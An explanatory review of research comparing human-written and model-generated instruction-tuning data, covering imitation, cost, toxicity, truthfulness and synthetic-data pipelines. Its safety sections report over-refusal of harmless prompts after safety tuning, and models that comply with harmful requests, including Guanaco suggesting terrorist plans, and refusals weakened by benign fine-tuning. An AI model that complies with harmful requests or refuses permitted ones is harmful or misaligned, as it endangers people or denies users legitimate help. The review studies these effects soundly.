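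One comparison was between two 65-billion-parameter models, one trained on the human mixture and the other, called Tülu, on the same mixture plus GPT4-Alpaca, ShareGPT and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming examples. The annotators preferred Tülu, and Wang and colleagues concluded that human-written datasets were "lacking in comparison". But Tülu had about twice as many training examples, including all the human-written ones. The result shows that distilled conversations improved a mixture consisting mainly of academic tasks, but not that they would have been better than an equal number of conversations written by volunteers.

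The annotators also helped show where GPT-4's judgment went wrong. GPT-4 gave the smallest Tülu model, with seven billion parameters, a higher win rate than the 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human mixture, but the annotators found more of the larger model's answers acceptable. They agreed with each other fairly often, with an agreement score of 0.84 on whether an answer was acceptable and 0.72 on which of two was better.

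### Does copying ChatGPT teach more than style?

ShareGPT came first on both AlpacaEval and the benchmark average. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a paper from the same spring, that such success is mostly superficial. They tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's and rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

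Results on benchmarks were much worse. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, LLaMA-13B scored 20 before it was tuned on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations and 15 afterward, while ChatGPT scored 31. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the model on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of the test, its score rose to 27. Training on ChatGPT's replies could therefore improve performance on one kind of task, but the broad collection of conversations did not improve factual knowledge.

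The models did learn ChatGPT's style from the conversations. On requests that ChatGPT had answered with a list, untuned LLaMA used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained model 81%, and ChatGPT, when asked again, 83%. In one example, the tuned model explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but got nearly everything wrong.

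Gudibande and colleagues think that a model gets almost all its knowledge from its original training, and that tuning only teaches it to use that knowledge. They also warn that replies containing facts the base model doesn't know may teach it to guess. Both points apply equally to replies written by people. If an OpenAssistant volunteer looked up an obscure date for a reply, the model trained on it had to learn to produce a date it didn't know.

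The paper therefore does not argue for human-written data, and it includes no model trained on such data for comparison. Gudibande and colleagues object to the idea that cheap copies would soon equal ChatGPT, but they recommend imitation to developers who have a strong base model and want to avoid paying people to write examples.

Wang and colleagues agreed that no open dataset had brought a model close to ChatGPT. But because they had found large differences between datasets, they thought imitation could bring significant improvements if the data covered enough skills and subjects. Their ShareGPT results support this, as the MMLU score rose from 42.3 to 49.3 and the GSM score almost doubled.

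These gains depended on how the team ran the tests. The MMLU scores above are from prompts without worked examples. With five worked examples, untuned LLaMA scored 46.4 and the ShareGPT model 47.7, so the gain shrank from 7.0 points to 1.3. Gudibande and colleagues also used five examples, which may be one reason they saw no improvement. The math gain appeared only when the models wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer directly, the score fell from 7.0 to 6.0.

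Much of the apparent new ability therefore came from better use of what the model already had. This is still valuable to users, who seldom put five worked examples before a question. It also means the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

### The same requests with different replies

Dolly and ShareGPT differ in their requests as well as their replies, so comparing them doesn't show how much the replies alone matter. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca happen to allow that test, because they pair the same requests with replies from different models. The win rate was 21.9% with replies from text-davinci-003 and 63.1% with replies from GPT-4.

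Feuer and Hegde (2025) did the same on a much larger scale in *WILDCHAT-50M*. They had more than 50 open models answer the same real users' messages, then tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 250,000 conversations from one model at a time. For six of these models, the tuned model's AlpacaEval score ranged from 13.4 to 41.0. Training on replies from Command R+, the largest of the six, produced the lowest score. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ranged only from 0.29 to 0.33.

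Better teachers also didn't reliably produce better students. When Feuer and Hegde compared two teachers and their students on six benchmarks, the better teacher had produced the better student only half the time, as would be expected by chance. Like the 2023 results, this suggests that who writes the replies strongly affects style but affects knowledge much less.

Unlike those two comparisons, *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) includes answers written by people. The researchers took existing math, common-sense and programming questions with human-written solutions and had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the same questions. They then trained two small models on each set of answers, using at most 1,000 examples, and tested them on new questions of the same kind. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the answers from GPT-4 or Claude gave better results than the human ones.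 The largest gain was on grade-school math, where one model got 43.4% right after training on human solutions and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's.

Extra detail doesn't seem to explain why models learned more from GPT-4's algebra solutions, which were about twice as long as the human ones. When Ren and colleagues told GPT-4 to work step by step, its solutions became even longer and the results got worse. One model solved 30.2% of algebra problems after training on GPT-4's ordinary solutions, 23.9% after training on the longer ones, and 20.6% after training on the human ones.

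Ren and colleagues think that models learn better from text that is familiar to them. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is the loss per token turned into a more intuitive number:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/n}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on a reply and $n$ is the number of tokens in it. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The human solutions had clearly higher perplexity than those from any of the models, including models from other companies.

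This is the most direct evidence here against human writing, but it doesn't cover the kind of requests people sent to OpenAssistant. A terse solution in a math dataset is very different from a volunteer's 200-word explanation of why we can't divide by zero. The two small models had also already been instruction-tuned, which may be why the style of other assistants was close to their own. A base model might give different results.

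### The same kind of replies with different requests

In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) asked whether people still needed to write the requests. They took about 454,000 opening messages that real users had sent to chatbots, removed the original replies, and had open models write new ones. They compared the results mainly with Magpie, a family of datasets in which a model wrote the requests as well. To create Magpie, a tuned model received only the text that normally comes before a user's message and generated a request to follow it.

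In two of the comparisons, the same model wrote the replies for both datasets and the number of examples was equal. The scores are for Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, where the maximum is 10:

| Writer of the replies | Examples | Requests by a model | Requests by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the gap entirely to the requests. Selection may also have contributed, because they chose the highest-scoring examples from a pool of over 450,000, keeping only about one in nine for the smaller comparison. Human requests also didn't always produce the better assistant. The base model OLMo-2-13B scored 6.85 after training on the best Magpie dataset and 6.49 after training on Ma and colleagues' dataset, though Magpie had the advantage of longer conversations and did worse on the first question of each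 pair.

The replies affected the score even more than the requests did. Ma and colleagues also tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the users' messages with their original replies, which 25 models had written in 2023. Even with the best original reply to each message, the tuned model scored only 4.15, compared with 6.82 with new replies from Llama-3.1-405B. That gap, about four times as large as those in the table, reflects about a year's progress in chatbots more than anything about human writing, but it explains why a developer might keep people's questions and discard old answers.

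### Replies that suit the base model

If familiarity helps, the best reply may depend on which model is trained on it. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) tested this in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*. For each of about 80,800 math, logic and programming problems, they collected correct solutions from several models. They then measured how probable each solution was under the base model, and trained that model on the most probable ones.

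This worked better than taking every solution from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model in the group. The average score rose by 2.7 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the base model. A developer who buys replies only from the best available model may therefore be wasting some money. The method doesn't depend on who wrote a solution, so it could in principle be used to choose between human and model replies, but Zhang and colleagues included only replies from models.

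They also found that a reply can be too familiar to the model being trained. When they trained a base model on solutions written by a tuned copy of itself, it scored lower on average than when trained on the original dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 36.8 to 29.4. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety, since a model learns little from text it would have written anyway.

Training on familiar replies may also make a model forget less of what it already knows. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), a system that rewrote expert demonstrations in the model's own style lowered the loss at the start of training and reduced forgetting. But *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) attributes forgetting more to developers pursuing the largest possible gain on the new task, which caused severe forgetting even with a method that learns from the model's own outputs.

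Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, returned to the question of style and knowledge. They reasoned that if students can't absorb a teacher's knowledge, that knowledge is only noise in the training replies. They therefore generated replies using two versions of the teacher, one from before its training as an assistant and one from after. Each possible next token $v$ gets the score

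$$s(v) = \log p_{\text{after}}(v) - \log p_{\text{before}}(v)$$

and the highest score wins. Suppose a reply could begin with "In" or "Here". Both versions give "In" a probability of 0.40, so its score is 0. The assistant gives "Here" 0.30 and the earlier version 0.03, for a score of 2.30. The method chooses "Here", the word that the assistant training made more likely. A further rule excludes tokens that the assistant itself finds too improbable, since the text would otherwise stop making sense.

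The requests were always the same 250,333 messages from real users. In all nine pairings of teacher and student, students trained on these replies had higher AlpacaEval win rates than students trained on the teacher's ordinary replies. A separate model rated the two sets of replies about equally good, so better writing doesn't explain the difference.

Ichinose and colleagues favored words that an untuned model rates as unlikely, while Zhang and colleagues favored whole replies that it rates as likely. Both results may hold, because the studies used different untuned models (the teacher's in one and the student's in the other) and different tests. Zhang and colleagues mainly measured math and programming, where an unfamiliar chain of reasoning is hard to follow. Ichinose and colleagues used other models to judge open-ended answers, where an assistant's manner matters more.

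### What the same money buys

Most of these studies compare datasets per example, but human data costs far more. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. They used preference data, in which each example has a better and a worse reply. They first tuned three base models on the better replies, then trained the models further to prefer the better replies to the worse ones.

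A human-labeled example cost an estimated $1.30 and a synthetic one about a cent, so a hundred dollars bought 76 human examples or almost 10,000 synthetic ones. For general helpfulness, synthetic data brought most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then stopped helping. The best human dataset, HelpSteer3, had little effect at that price, but results kept improving as more of it was bought. At $13,000, it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three base models. For summarizing Reddit posts, human data had not caught up even at $13,000.

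"Human" means something different here than it does for Dolly. In HelpSteer3, people followed explicit guidelines to judge replies written by assistants. Another of the datasets, SHP, does contain replies written by people. They are Reddit comments, and the preferred one is whichever got more votes despite being posted later.

SHP did worst. All three base models performed worse after tuning on it than before, and filtering the comments by subject and score didn't solve the problem. Banerjee and colleagues point out that votes reward jokes and visibility as well as helpfulness, and that people on a forum don't write like an assistant. OpenAssistant's volunteers were instructed to write like one.

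## Did the models decline to produce harmful content?

Some models declined, but not reliably. Models trained on OpenAssistant's conversations produced far less hateful text than models trained on Dolly's records, but one of the OpenAssistant-trained models gave unsafe answers to about half of the malicious instructions in a small test. Training on Dolly's records hardly reduced hateful output. Chat models that already refused harmful requests usually refused fewer of them after researchers trained them on Dolly's records.

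These tests all measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. None of them measures the separate problem of a model acting against its user, for example by deceiving them or quietly sabotaging their work.

### Hateful text

ToxiGen is a collection of prompts built to elicit hateful text about particular groups, such as women, Muslims or Native Americans. A typical prompt lists several hateful statements about one group and leaves the model to continue. Wang and colleagues, who had tuned LLaMA on twelve datasets, gave each model 500 of these prompts for each of 14 groups. A classifier trained to recognize toxic text then judged the continuations. The table shows the percentage it called toxic for seven- and 13-billion-parameter models, along with the average number of turns and the average reply length in the training data:

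| Training data | Turns | Reply tokens | Toxic, 7B | Toxic, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned LLaMA) | | | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Dolly | 1.0 | 91.3 | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| OpenAssistant | 1.6 | 212.5 | 39.2% | 5.2% |
| Alpaca | 1.0 | 64.6 | 63.2% | 58.1% |
| Baize | 3.1 | 52.8 | 77.2% | 41.2% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 1.0 | 161.8 | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| ShareGPT | 3.2 | 357.8 | 5.5% | 2.5% |

Training on Dolly made little difference. The small drop at 13 billion parameters, from 82.6% to 78.9%, may come from differences in the test setup rather than from the employees' writing. Untuned LLaMA received the bare prompts and stopped at the first new line, while the tuned models received the prompts as a user's request and could write up to 512 tokens.

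OpenAssistant made a large difference, but how large varied greatly between the two models. The seven-billion-parameter model wrote toxic text in response to 95.2% of the prompts about Jewish people, 72.0% of those about women and 8.0% of those about Asian people. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.0%, 0.4% and 0.8%. Dolly's rates for single groups also changed sharply with model size, but some rose instead of falling. For prompts about Native Americans, the rate was 1.2% for the smaller Dolly model and 97.2% for the larger one.

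Results for prompts about the same group are evidently correlated, so each percentage in the table is based on far fewer than 7,000 independent tests. The larger model may have learned more from the volunteers, but two models are too few to show a trend, and part of the difference may be due to chance.

A low score can also reflect a refusal, a rebuttal of the hateful statements or a harmless change of subject, because the classifier measures only whether the text is toxic. ChatGPT itself wrote toxic text for 27.7% of the prompts, eleven times the rate of the larger model trained on ShareGPT's conversations, most of which came from ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models trained on such data had overfitted to refusals and declined anything even moderately toxic. Refusing every prompt wouldn't worsen a model's score, because ToxiGen doesn't test whether the model still answers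 harmless questions about the same groups.

### What separates OpenAssistant from Dolly?

People wrote both datasets, so human authorship can't explain the gap between them. At least four differences might explain it. OpenAssistant had rules about harm, longer replies and conversations with several turns, and some of its volunteers may have pasted in text from ChatGPT. The other datasets in the study help narrow down the explanation.

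The conversational format is the weakest explanation for the low toxicity. GPT4-Alpaca contains only single exchanges, yet the models trained on it wrote almost no toxic text. Baize consists of conversations ChatGPT had with itself, about three turns each, and the models trained on it wrote much more toxic text. Training on conversations is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to learn to avoid hateful text.

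Reply length fits the results better, since the three datasets with the longest replies had the three lowest rates at 13 billion parameters. A model trained to write long explanations might comment on a list of insults instead of adding another. But length doesn't predict the rates among the other nine datasets. Dolly has the longest replies of those nine, yet only two of the others led to a higher rate at that size. The replies in the three datasets with the longest replies also came from sources likely to avoid harmful content, whether GPT-4, ChatGPT and similar chatbots, or volunteers with rules about harm.

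Text pasted from ChatGPT would not make a model decline harmful requests just because ChatGPT wrote it. ChatGPT wrote all of Baize's training conversations, but the larger Baize model produced toxic text 41.2% of the time. Pasted text could matter more if it contained refusals. Baize's data may have lacked them because ChatGPT wrote both sides of each conversation and was unlikely to write harmful requests. OpenAssistant's team deleted messages with phrases typical of ChatGPT, but a refusal without such a phrase would have stayed in the dataset.

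That leaves long replies, the volunteers' rules and stray ChatGPT refusals as possible explanations, and the Tülu study can't separate their effects. Someone could test them by training one model on OpenAssistant's data with the replies shortened to Dolly's length, and another with all the refusals removed.

Mixing in other data also easily diluted whatever the volunteers' conversations taught. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on the study's human mixture, which included all of those conversations, wrote toxic text for 76.9% of the prompts, almost as often as the model trained on Dolly alone. Larger models did better, with 34.5% at 30 billion parameters and 25.3% at 65 billion.

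### False statements

Wang and colleagues also tested honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of about 800 questions that invite common misconceptions. One classifier judged whether each answer was true and another whether it was informative. A model could score perfectly on truth by saying it has no comment, so the main result is the share of answers that were both. For 13-billion-parameter models, the results were:

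| Training data | Informative | True | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 98.8% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| OpenAssistant | 91.3% | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| ShareGPT | 91.2% | 68.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 87.5% | 69.0% | 56.7% |

ChatGPT scored 75.2% on the combined measure. The two sizes of untuned LLaMA scored 26.2% and 23.6%, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which size got which score.

The OpenAssistant model leads the Dolly model by 15.7 points on the combined measure, and evasion can't explain the lead because uninformative answers don't count toward the score. The OpenAssistant model did evade more often, giving uninformative answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the Dolly model. Both results fit the way people wrote the data, since OpenAssistant's rules favored admitting ignorance over guessing and Dolly's records probably contain few such admissions. But the datasets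 also differ in length and format, so this is only suggestive evidence of a cause.

Evasion was a bigger problem for one of the models trained on ShareGPT. With 30 billion parameters, it gave true answers 81.4% of the time but informative answers only 71.0% of the time. Its combined score was 52.5%, lower than the score of the model less than half its size.

### Direct requests for help with harm

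How a model continues a list of insults may not predict how it responds when someone asks for help with a crime. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested responses to harmful requests more directly in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They wrote 100 malicious instructions with GPT-3's help, such as a request for ways to make money by breaking the law, and read the models' first 50 answers themselves.

A seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca's data gave 44 unsafe answers out of 50. The data included no examples dedicated to safety, and an OpenAI model had written the replies. The result therefore points to a risk of ordinary instruction data in general, rather than one specific to human-written data.

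Guanaco, which Dettmers and colleagues had trained on OpenAssistant's top-ranked replies, gave 24 unsafe answers out of 50. The gap between Guanaco and Alpaca is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison was uneven because the models had different standing instructions. Guanaco's described an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", whereas Alpaca's only told the model to complete the request.

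In its worst answers, Guanaco gave suggestions for planning a terrorist attack, explained how to manipulate people, listed racist jokes and wrote that women must be oppressed. In many other cases, it told the user that something might be illegal and then suggested ways to do it anyway, for instance when asked where to buy a gun without a license.

OpenAssistant's rules told volunteers to warn users about danger and not to dodge the question, so a model trained on their replies could easily have learned to warn and then help. The conversations probably contained few flat refusals to learn from. Long replies and a conversational format would not explain this habit, and ChatGPT more often refused outright. This is some evidence that the rules themselves had an effect, though not always a good one.

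Bianchi and colleagues concluded from Guanaco's refusals that OpenAssistant's data must include some examples relevant to safety. They also noted that models trained on ShareGPT inherit some of ChatGPT's caution, and that Vicuna refused to explain how to kill someone.

TrustLLM, a 2024 set of trustworthiness tests, lists "Oasst-12b" and a small Vicuna model among the few that handled disparaging questions fairly. Most other models showed bias toward particular attributes. Judging by its name, Oasst-12b is probably OpenAssistant's Pythia-12B. At least one released version of that model had also trained on distilled data, so the result can't be credited to the volunteers' data alone. TrustLLM also found that Llama 2 and most proprietary models were more robust than other open models on traditional language tasks.

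### A few hundred safety examples

Bianchi and colleagues then tried to make the Alpaca-tuned model safer. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies from Anthropic's models, then used GPT-3.5-turbo to turn the questions into instructions and write safe replies, most of which were refusals. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca's data and tuned LLaMA on each mixture.

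Adding 100 safety examples made the answers less harmful, according to a model trained on people's ratings of harm, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced harm substantially. The additions had no clear effect on ordinary tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score was 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000, and the win rate on general requests stayed within the margin of error.

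A hundred safety examples among 20,000 ordinary ones make up about 0.5% of the data. The same share of Guanaco's roughly 9,000 training examples would be 45. A few dozen refusals in OpenAssistant's conversations, whether volunteers wrote them or pasted them from ChatGPT, might therefore explain part of the difference between OpenAssistant and Dolly.

The examples had to show an actual refusal. Bianchi and colleagues also tested MPT-7B-Chat, an open model trained partly on Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harm, where replies often avoid a harmful question without declining it. MPT-7B-Chat refused many malicious instructions, but it often claimed not to understand the request and asked the user to rephrase it. On a scale from zero (harmless) to four (very harmful), its answers averaged 1.65, compared with 1.22 for the Alpaca-tuned model with 500 safety examples.

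The wording of the added examples also mattered. When they were questions, such as how to break into a house, their effect didn't fully carry over to commands, and the model more often complied with commands such as an order to write a guide to breaking in.

Training on safety examples led to over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tried 50 safe prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds or where to shoot a photo. With 2,000 safety examples, the model gave needlessly cautious answers to more than half of these prompts. They think this happened partly because the added data included too few safe requests that resemble unsafe ones.

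A model that refuses more isn't necessarily safer, either. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.3% of the harmful ones, while Airavata refused 40.7% and still complied with 11.7%. OpenAssistant's low ToxiGen score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

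Bianchi and colleagues turned some hateful instructions into questions about the model's opinion. The model tuned only on Alpaca's ordinary data disagreed when asked whether it thought violence against women was a migrants' issue, but it complied when told to write a reason why it was. This suggests that the problem lies less in the model's knowledge than in how it responds to instructions. The wording should have mattered less if ordinary demonstrations taught a model to behave decently in general. Alpaca's demonstrations seem to have taught the model to carry out instructions even when it would reject the same claim in conversation.

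### Dolly made safety-trained models refuse less

Developers often take a finished chat model and train it further for their own purposes. This makes it possible to see what ordinary demonstrations do to a model that already refuses. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that Dolly's and Alpaca's data both weakened refusals, though neither dataset is meant to do any harm. GPT-4 rated the answers to 330 harmful instructions, and the table gives the share that received the highest harmfulness score:

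| Chat model | Dolly, before | Dolly, after | Alpaca, before | Alpaca, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% |

Both models still avoided the worst kind of answer in most cases. Harmfulness increased more in some areas than others, including malware, fraud and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might have forgotten part of their safety training, or that training to be helpful might have conflicted with their training to be harmless.

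Later studies repeated the finding. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model and a Mistral model on Dolly and Alpaca, using copies from which Qi and colleagues had removed safety-related questions. They measured how many of 440 unsafe instructions the models fulfilled. The share rose substantially in every case, but the exact figure varied with the random seed, a number that determines details such as the order of the training examples. After four passes through Dolly's data, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the instructions, depending on the seed.

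Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to Dolly's questions. This did far less damage to its safety than training on the employees' answers, and after one pass the model was slightly safer than before. The harm therefore came from the new content or style of the employees' answers, not from training itself. Alpaca's answers, which a model wrote, had a similar effect, so the harm didn't depend on human authorship.

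It is not entirely clear which versions of the models these experiments started from. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their paper links to versions that Meta and Mistral released as base models. If they used those versions, the models probably refused few requests before the training, and the results show what happens when a base model learns to follow instructions from Dolly. That would be closer to how Databricks used the data. Still, a model that fulfills about three-quarters of unsafe instructions is not a fully cooperative assistant.

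A model can also fulfill a request without causing harm. For requests to write hate speech, Fraser and colleagues also measured how toxic the answers were. Training on Dolly made the Mistral model's answers more toxic, but the Llama model's answers changed little, even though it fulfilled more requests. One of the Llama model's answers that counted as fulfilling a request was essentially harmless.

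The largest replication used newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained seven chat models on samples from several ordinary datasets, with three random seeds each, and tested them on 288 harmful requests. These are the percentages of requests with which the models complied:

| Chat model | Before | After Dolly | After Alpaca |
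|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–57.6% | 34.4–59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 24.7–32.3% | 24.7–26.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–51.7% | 63.5–67.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 9.7–18.1% | 18.1–23.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 29.2–47.6% | 19.4–29.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 11.1–19.1% | 16.3–24.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 16.3–21.9% | 13.2–21.9% |

Dolly raised compliance in all 21 runs, and by at least ten percentage points in 18 of them. The median rise was 22 points, the same as for Alpaca. Grade-school mathematics and medical exam questions usually had little effect, though the mathematics data weakened OLMo's refusals by 23 to 35 points. Training on a narrow task therefore tends to leave refusals intact, while training on many kinds of instructions weakens them. It makes little difference whether a person or a model wrote the replies.

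Cao and colleagues could also test the idea that the models had forgotten what is harmful. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and separates two kinds of input with a straight boundary. They fitted the probe to each original chat model, then applied it unchanged to the versions trained on ordinary data. To measure how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests were, they used

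$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

where the two $\mu$ are the average scores and $\sigma$ is the typical spread within each group. If the averages are 6 apart and the spread is 1, $d'$ is 6. If further training brings the averages to within 3 of each other, half of the separation remains.

At the last token of the request, the models whose refusals had weakened kept all of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests. The probe still distinguished the two almost perfectly, even in models that complied with most of the harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, just before the model chooses its first word, the same models kept a median of only 38% of that separation. Harmful requests had moved closer to the harmless ones, and the shift was largest when the model went on to comply.

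A probe shows what information a model's activity contains, but the model may not use all of it. Even so, the models still represented the request as harmful while refusing less reliably, which suggests they had not simply forgotten what was harmful. Bianchi and colleagues' model similarly rejected a hateful claim when asked for its opinion but argued for it when instructed to. Base models may learn a great deal about right and wrong from ordinary text, but Dolly's demonstrations included few examples of acting on that knowledge when an instruction conflicted with it.

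## Why did open developers move from human-written to synthetic data after 2023?

Open developers moved to synthetic data mainly because they wanted far more examples than volunteers could write, especially in mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers. They kept some of the volunteers' work. Two large open recipes from 2025 each contain about 7,000 OpenAssistant conversations, as many as a 2024 recipe, but the total number of examples has grown into the millions.

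### The human share of open recipes

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), whose researchers had worked on the 2023 comparison of twelve datasets, has documented its later mixtures in detail. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of 939,344 examples, and *Olmo 3* (2025) does the same for a mixture more than twice as large. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual model from Switzerland.

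The table counts examples with replies that people wrote to train an assistant. These come from OpenAssistant, Dolly, No Robots and Aya, plus a few fixed answers the developers wrote themselves. The table excludes academic datasets such as FLAN.

| Recipe | Examples | From OpenAssistant | Human share without Aya | Human share with Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's Falcon-40B, mixed data, 2023 | 88,407 | 29,899 | 50% | |
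| Tülu, 2023 | About 490,000 | 34,795 | 10% | |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | 939,344 | 7,132 | 1.8% | 12.4% |
| Apertus, 2025 | 4,184,087 | 7,047 | 0.2% | |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 2025 | 2,152,112 | 7,132 | 0.3% | 5.0% |

Ai2 cut its OpenAssistant portion sharply after 2023 and hasn't changed it since, so the human-written share later fell because the rest of the data grew. None of the three later recipes includes Dolly. No Robots supplied 9,500 examples to Tülu 3, but Olmo 3 doesn't use it, probably because of its license, since Olmo 3's developers filtered out non-commercial data.

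Ai2 also made Olmo 3 Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The smaller of its two training mixtures contains 6,647 prompts from OpenAssistant and 97,156 from Aya, and the mixture for the seven-billion-parameter model has slightly more of each. In both, the developers replaced the volunteers' replies with new ones written by DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model.

The open assistants Tülu 2 and Zephyr came between the first Tülu and Tülu 3. Tülu 2's developers used OpenAssistant prompts again, and both teams used UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which models wrote and graded the replies. By late 2024, Lambert and colleagues considered Tülu 2 and Zephyr outdated on many measures. Ai2 then applied the Tülu 3 recipe to its next model with a focus on permissively licensed data, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

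These recipes are unusual because they are public. Lambert and colleagues noted that, as of November 2024, no developer of a top-50 model in Chatbot Arena had released the data used to turn that model into an assistant.

### What Meta and Nvidia said about their own data

In mid-2023, Meta still preferred a small amount of careful human writing. *Llama 2* (2023) reports, under the heading "Quality Is All You Need", that many outside datasets lacked diversity and quality, particularly for conversation. Meta therefore collected its own demonstrations and stopped at 27,540, having found that tens of thousands were enough for a good result. To check the writers' work, the team compared 180 of their replies with samples from the model, whose output was evidently already good enough to make the comparison useful.

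A year later, Meta gave its models a larger role. Lambert and colleagues place Llama 3 among the recipes that combine human and synthetic data over several rounds of training. For the part of Llama 3 that interprets images, Meta assembled a small set of examples, all rewritten and checked "either by humans or our best models", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta had kept Llama 2's approach of using a small, vetted set, but no longer required people to do the vetting.

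Nvidia went further the same year. Its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) states that models generated over 98% of the data used for instruction tuning and preference training. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, half for instruction tuning and half for preferences. Nvidia explained that collecting good data from people was slow and expensive, and that the existing permissively licensed datasets were becoming "increasingly inadequate" for training the best assistants.

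### How a pipeline produces an example

Part of Tülu 3's data teaches a model to follow exact instructions, such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs". A program can check whether a reply complies.

Lambert and colleagues first wrote 33 sample instructions by hand, covering 25 kinds of constraint. They then took about 250,000 personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, such as "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks". Given a persona and one of the samples, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a new request that such a person might make. For example, the researcher might ask for an explanation of overfitting in exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4o also wrote the replies, producing 29,980 pairs of requests and replies.

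The personas add variety, because language models tend to repeat themselves when asked to write thousands of requests. Nvidia dealt with the same problem by having a model list broad topics, then subtopics, and then write a question about each subtopic. The model then wrote a more detailed version of each question, since the first drafts were usually very short. Nvidia later based its personas on census statistics so that they would resemble a real population. Ai2 used these personas for about 220,000 of the Olmo 3 Think examples, according to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026).

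Developers then filter the data. Lambert and colleagues removed empty replies and any that mentioned a model or its developer. They also checked for overlap between training prompts and test questions, which they defined as more than half of a test question's tokens lying in eight-token sequences that also occurred in a single training prompt. Olmo 3's developers ran generated programs against test cases and kept only those that worked. For open-ended replies, some developers train a separate model to grade quality. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese models, trained one on 500,000 conversations that another model had graded, then used it to score replies from 1 to 5.

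Preference training needs a worse reply to pair with each good one. To produce the worse reply, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o loosen the constraint in the request, for instance from "exactly three paragraphs" to "a few paragraphs". A reply to the looser request might be sensible, but it breaks the original constraint, so it becomes the rejected reply.

For ordinary requests, they sampled replies from four models. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They labeled the reply with the highest average "chosen" and a random reply with a lower average "rejected".

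The model then learns from the pairs through direct preference optimization, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model. For a request $x$ with chosen reply $y_c$ and rejected reply $y_r$, the version used for Tülu 3 has this loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

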